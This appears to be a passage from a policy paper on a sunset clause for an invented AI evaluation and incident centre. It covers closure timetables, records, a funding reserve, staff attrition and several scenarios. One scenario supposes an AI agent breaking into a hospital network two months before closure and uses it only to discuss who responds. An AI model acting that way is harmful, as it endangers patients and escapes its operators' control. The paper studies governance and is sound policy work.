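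Dalton and colleagues think that closure deadlines should be adjustable, and they consider Public Health England's delay necessary. That is good advice when ministers want a closure finished. It is riskier for a body whose managers might prefer it to survive, because they could gain time by falling behind. Under line 9, unfinished paperwork goes to the liquidator and the closing date doesn't move. A firm date can also do damage if ministers choose it late. The Ministry of Justice rushed to abolish probation trusts before the 2015 election, without a pilot, and a parliamentary committee put the unexpected cost at £467 million. The invented centre's staff, by contrast, would know their closing date two years ahead.

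Line 3 requires a review because there might not be one otherwise. The Institute for Government notes that Britain has had no cross-government programme for reviewing public bodies since March 2025. The reviewer considers each function separately because of cases like the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of English local government until 2015. By 2014 ministers had abolished or privatised most of its work. According to senior figures from the commission, an impact assessment suggested that moving its last few functions elsewhere would cost more in the long run than keeping them, but ministers went ahead to "finish the job". These officials were defending their old employer, but the government later planned to recreate some of what it had abolished.

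The separate vote in line 4 stops anyone from hiding the extension in a spending bill, although a later legislature could change the rule. The developers have no vote because the centre judges their products. In Britain, a minister could propose the extension in an order that both Houses of Parliament had to approve. In the United States, it would have to be an ordinary law, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't change legal rights by a resolution that bypasses the president. The Cabinet Office's Agencies and Public Bodies Team (2006) advised that laws creating public bodies should either fix their lifetime or let ministers wind them up later, normally by an order that takes effect unless Parliament objects. That procedure is reasonable for closing a body, but an extension should require Parliament's active approval.

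The budget requirement in line 5 prevents the founders from naming a successor that is too weak to do the work. The real American testing centre would need far more than the $10 million a year reported in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) to absorb the evaluation half of a $60 million body. The successor also needs legal authority to spend that money. The National Audit Office's *Reorganising arm's length bodies* (2012) reports that the auditor qualified his opinion on the accounts of several new British bodies because they started work before Parliament authorised it.

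Line 6's ban on destroying evidence follows American practice. The US National Archives and Records Administration's *Checklist for Securing Federal Entity Records in Drawdown* requires agencies to keep records under a legal hold intact and accessible. It also tells them to keep funding their cloud and file storage contracts. In Britain, The National Archives' *Machinery of Government and organisational change* makes both the old and new holders responsible for keeping information unchanged during a transfer. For the invented centre, that means checking the incident logs before and after the transfer.

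Line 7 requires telling staff first, which governments often fail to do. In three of the six British closures, staff learned of the closure from a leak or a media announcement. Public Health England's staff read about its abolition in a Sunday newspaper while they were working on the pandemic. One interviewee estimated that managing the abolition then took about 20 per cent of senior managers' working hours through some of the worst months of COVID-19. The retention pay is meant to slow departures.

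Line 8 contains the saving clause and explicitly ends joint delays, so that a last-minute agreement can't remain in force after the centre closes. Line 9 puts the liquidator outside the centre, because staff who handle their own closure have a reason to keep finding work. An existing office could serve as liquidator. The US General Services Administration, which provides property and administrative services to federal agencies, has offered to help temporary commissions from their creation to their "decommissioning", according to its page *Support Services for Presidential or Congressional Commissions and Boards*.

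### Steps in official guidance that the clause omits

British guidance is a useful check on the clause. The government's current public page, *Public bodies*, tells any department considering a closure to speak first to the Public Bodies team in the Cabinet Office, but doesn't describe the steps. The 2006 guide and the National Audit Office's guide are more detailed and cover several matters that the nine lines miss.

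The final accounts matter most. The centre will probably close partway through a financial year, and its director and finance staff will have left before anyone can complete the accounts. The Agencies and Public Bodies Team wanted the closing law to specify who prepares, approves and signs them, and who pays the auditors. The National Audit Office adds that a new signatory should get assurances about financial controls from the old one, and that the audit committee should stay in place until the end. In *Public Bodies Reform a Guide for Internal Auditors*, internal auditors support the head of the closing body up to the date of closure and handover.

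Other laws may also mention the centre. If a separate statute required developers to report breaches to the Joint Evaluation and Incident Centre, they would still have a legal duty to report to an office that no longer existed. The 2006 guide covers such references, along with redundancy pay and pensions. It also says that when a body sells assets bought with public grants, an appropriate share of the proceeds should return to the government. For the invented centre, the government's share would be half, and each developer would receive a tenth.

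A tenth line would cover most of this:

10. *Accounts and other laws.* The liquidator prepares and signs the final accounts, pays any redundancy and pension costs, and divides the proceeds of asset sales in proportion to what each party contributed. From the day a function moves, any law that names the centre applies to the successor.

The timetable should cover contracts and debts. The National Audit Office suggests renewing contracts month by month if they expire shortly before closure, so that the body doesn't pay for services it no longer needs. It also warns that people who owe the body money may not pay once they know it is closing, and that hurried sales can lose money. An Institute for Government account of the creation of Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, describes how closures expose "a web of existing contracts" that can surprise the departments that inherit them. If the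 body waited until its final month to list its contracts, it would be too late to prevent this.

### The timetable

The National Archives' *Dissolution and Privatisation of Public Bodies* (2011) sets out the closure of a body's records in a table with an owner, a time and evidence of completion for each action. The same format works for closing the whole body, because people can't report a task as "on track" without showing what they have finished.

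| Time | What has to be finished | Owner | Test of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Closure reserve; list of functions, contracts, data and legal protections | Director | The money is in a separate account, and every function has a named successor |
| Month 6 | Records plan; check of which contracts can move or end early | Head of operations | The national archives has approved the plan, and no contract binds the centre past month 24 |
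| Month 12 | Successors' answers; start of the computer transfer | Heads of the successors | Signed acceptances with approved budgets, and a sample of files opens on the new system |
| Month 15 | Independent review; start of paired work | National auditor; director | The review is public, and each successor has staff working at the centre |
| Month 18 | Extension vote or start of the wind-down; first readiness tests | Legislature; heads of the successors | A recorded vote or a closure notice to all staff, and written test results |
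| Month 21 | Successors lead new evaluations and receive new incident reports | Heads of the successors | An outside judge has passed each one |
| Month 24 | Closure; handover to the liquidator | Director | Old model accounts no longer work, and the liquidator has signed for everything left |
| One year after closure | Final accounts, claims, debts and asset sales | Liquidator | The legislature has the audited accounts, and no contract remains open |
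| Five years after closure | Decision on every archived file | Heads of the successors | A signed list shows whether each file was kept, published or destroyed, and the developers have any unused money |

If the legislature extends the centre, the wind-down starts at month 30 instead of month 18, and the steps at months 21 and 24 also happen a year later. The successors' acceptances remain binding, so they can't withdraw during the extra year.

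The records work needs to start early because once the experts have left, nobody can say which of two similar test files contains the final version. The National Archives advises making decisions about disposal and sensitivity while the experts are still available. It also tells staff not to remove or destroy personal files and "working copies", because these may be the only record of some work. The centre's website should be captured for the last time at least six weeks before closure, around the middle of month 23. Anything posted later, including a final safety notice, would also need to go on a successor's site.

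### The closure reserve

The reserve starts with three costs, all based on assumed figures.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Retention pay | 90 staff × $250,000 average salary × 20% | $4.5 million |
| Archive | 5 years × $0.8 million | $4.0 million |
| Settling contracts | Estimate | $3.0 million |
| Total | | $11.5 million |

That is 19 per cent of a year's budget, or $2.3 million from each developer. The developers should pay it at the start, because it will be harder to collect in month 23 from a company that dislikes its test results or has lost interest. The National Audit Office recommends agreeing a budget for closure and keeping it separate from everyday spending. An American version would need permission in the statute to hold the developers' money this way, since federal agencies normally have to pay what they receive into the Treasury.

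The reserve doesn't cover the centre's running costs during the wind-down, which come out of its ordinary budget. It also leaves out severance and the cost of a liquidator. One month's severance for 75 people would be about $1.6 million, and a liquidator with four staff on the same average salary would cost $1 million for a year. Adding both raises the reserve to $14.1 million, or about $2.8 million per developer. Some of the severance may be unnecessary, because staff on loan will return to their employers and others will move to a successor.

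### How many staff would be left

If a fraction *r* of the staff leaves each month and nobody replaces them, 90 × (1 − *r*)^*n* remain after *n* months.

| Time | Staff left if 6% leave each month | Staff left if 3% leave each month |
|---|---|---|
| Month 18 | 90 | 90 |
| Month 21 | 75 | 82 |
| Month 22 | 70 | 80 |
| Month 24 | 62 | 75 |

At 6 per cent, more than a fifth of posts would be vacant by month 22, which is a reason to have the successors leading the work by month 21. At 3 per cent, the share of vacant posts would stay just under a fifth until the centre closed.

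The averages do not show the risk of losing particular people. Suppose only three testers can run the hardest biological evaluation, and each decides independently whether to leave. If each has a 6 per cent chance of leaving in any month, the chance that all three stay for six months is 0.94^18, or 33 per cent. At 3 per cent a month, it is 58 per cent. The centre is therefore quite likely to lose at least one of them even if retention pay works well, so their successors should train with them from month 15.

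Retention pay also looks expensive per extra person kept. If it halved departures from 6 to 3 per cent, the centre would pay $50,000 each to 75 people and have 13 more staff than it would without the payments. That is about $290,000 for each extra person, more than a year's salary. Most of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway. The director could get more for the same $4.5 million by offering $150,000 to each of the 30 people whose work would be hardest to hand over. But the others might resent this, and the centre needs its accountants and records staff until the last day.

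### A serious incident in month 22

Suppose the legislature has declined to extend the centre, and two months before closure an AI agent breaks into a hospital network. The backstop date does not change because line 2 already allows a limited response team to continue for up to 90 days, so nobody has to reconsider extending the whole centre during a crisis.

The clause doesn't make clear who is in charge. The cyber agency has been receiving new reports since month 21, but the minister can also keep the centre's own team and powers, so the agency and the centre might each assume that the other is warning the hospitals. Britain faced overlapping responsibilities in 2021, when a private laboratory called Immensa reported incorrect COVID-19 test results. NHS Test and Trace suspended its contract with the laboratory two weeks after the new UK Health Security Agency began operating, but formal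 responsibility for the spending stayed with a senior official in the health department until March 2022. According to Dalton and colleagues, it was much easier to see who was accountable because the transition team had recorded who was responsible for each function on each date.

The centre should keep the same kind of record. Line 2 should also say: "Once a successor has passed its readiness test, it leads the response to any new incident, and the centre's staff work under its direction. Until then, the centre leads." The extra team also needs access to the model involved and legal protection for technical help. The access and the protection should both end when the 90 days end.

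The reserve does not cover this team either. Keeping 20 people for another three months would cost $1.25 million in salaries, plus $250,000 if they received retention pay at the same rate. That would bring the full reserve to $15.6 million, 26 per cent of a year's budget, or about $3.1 million per developer. If no incident occurs, the liquidator returns the money.

### Loss of public funding in month 9

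The clause works badly if the government stops paying in month 9. Line 1 would not start the wind-down until month 18, and the centre would legally remain open until month 24, so it would have to operate for fifteen months on half its income. Neither successor would have accepted the work yet, and the independent review would not be due until month 15.

The reserve would be safe in its separate account, and the developers would still contribute $2.5 million a month. Salaries take about $1.9 million of that, so the centre could pay its staff but would have to cut its other spending from about $3.1 million a month to $0.6 million. That would leave too little computing time for serious model testing. The developers would also be paying the entire cost of the organisation that judges their models, so the centre should not start new evaluations even if they offered more money.

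Two amendments are necessary. The first is to line 1: "If public funding stops for 60 days, the wind-down starts and lasts six months. The developers keep paying until it ends." The 43-day US government shutdown of autumn 2025 would not have reached the 60-day limit, so an ordinary budget dispute need not close the centre. If funding stopped at month 9, the wind-down would start at about month 11 and finish at about month 17.

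The second is to line 5: "If the centre closes early, the successors must take over its records and incident channel, whether or not they have accepted its other work." The cyber agency can probably add a reporting channel in a few months. Evaluation would be harder to save, since the testing institute would have to fund it from its own budget. The minister should have to tell the legislature within 30 days which tests will stop. A new government that opposed the centre could still repeal the whole clause, but until then the developers would at least know where to send a warning.

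### One developer leaving in month 14

One developer leaving doesn't close the centre or change who can extend it, because the developers never had a vote. The departing developer has also paid its share of the reserve. But the clause doesn't cover how a developer leaves, what it still owes, or what happens to the information it received from its four rivals.

Without a notice period, the centre would lose $500,000 a month for the ten months to closure, or $5 million. The founders should add an eleventh line: "A developer may leave on 90 days' public notice and must pay until the notice ends. Its share of the reserve stays in the account until the liquidator finishes. The developer must delete what it received from other developers, except material needed for an investigation, and may not use any of it commercially. The centre keeps its own findings about the developer's models."

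With this line the gap falls to $3.5 million, or 7 per cent of the centre's $50 million budget for those ten months. The centre can probably manage by testing fewer models rather than charging the other four members more, since higher charges might encourage another to leave. The timing is awkward for the national auditor, whose review is due a month after the announcement. The auditor should publish the review on time and add a short supplement on the departure before the vote at month 18.

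The founders should also set a minimum membership of three developers, with the wind-down starting whenever fewer remain. With only two, meetings would look much more like private talks between rivals, and the incident channel would no longer cover most of the industry. The amendments still can't make the departing company submit its next model for testing. If the legislature considers those tests essential, it has to require them by law.
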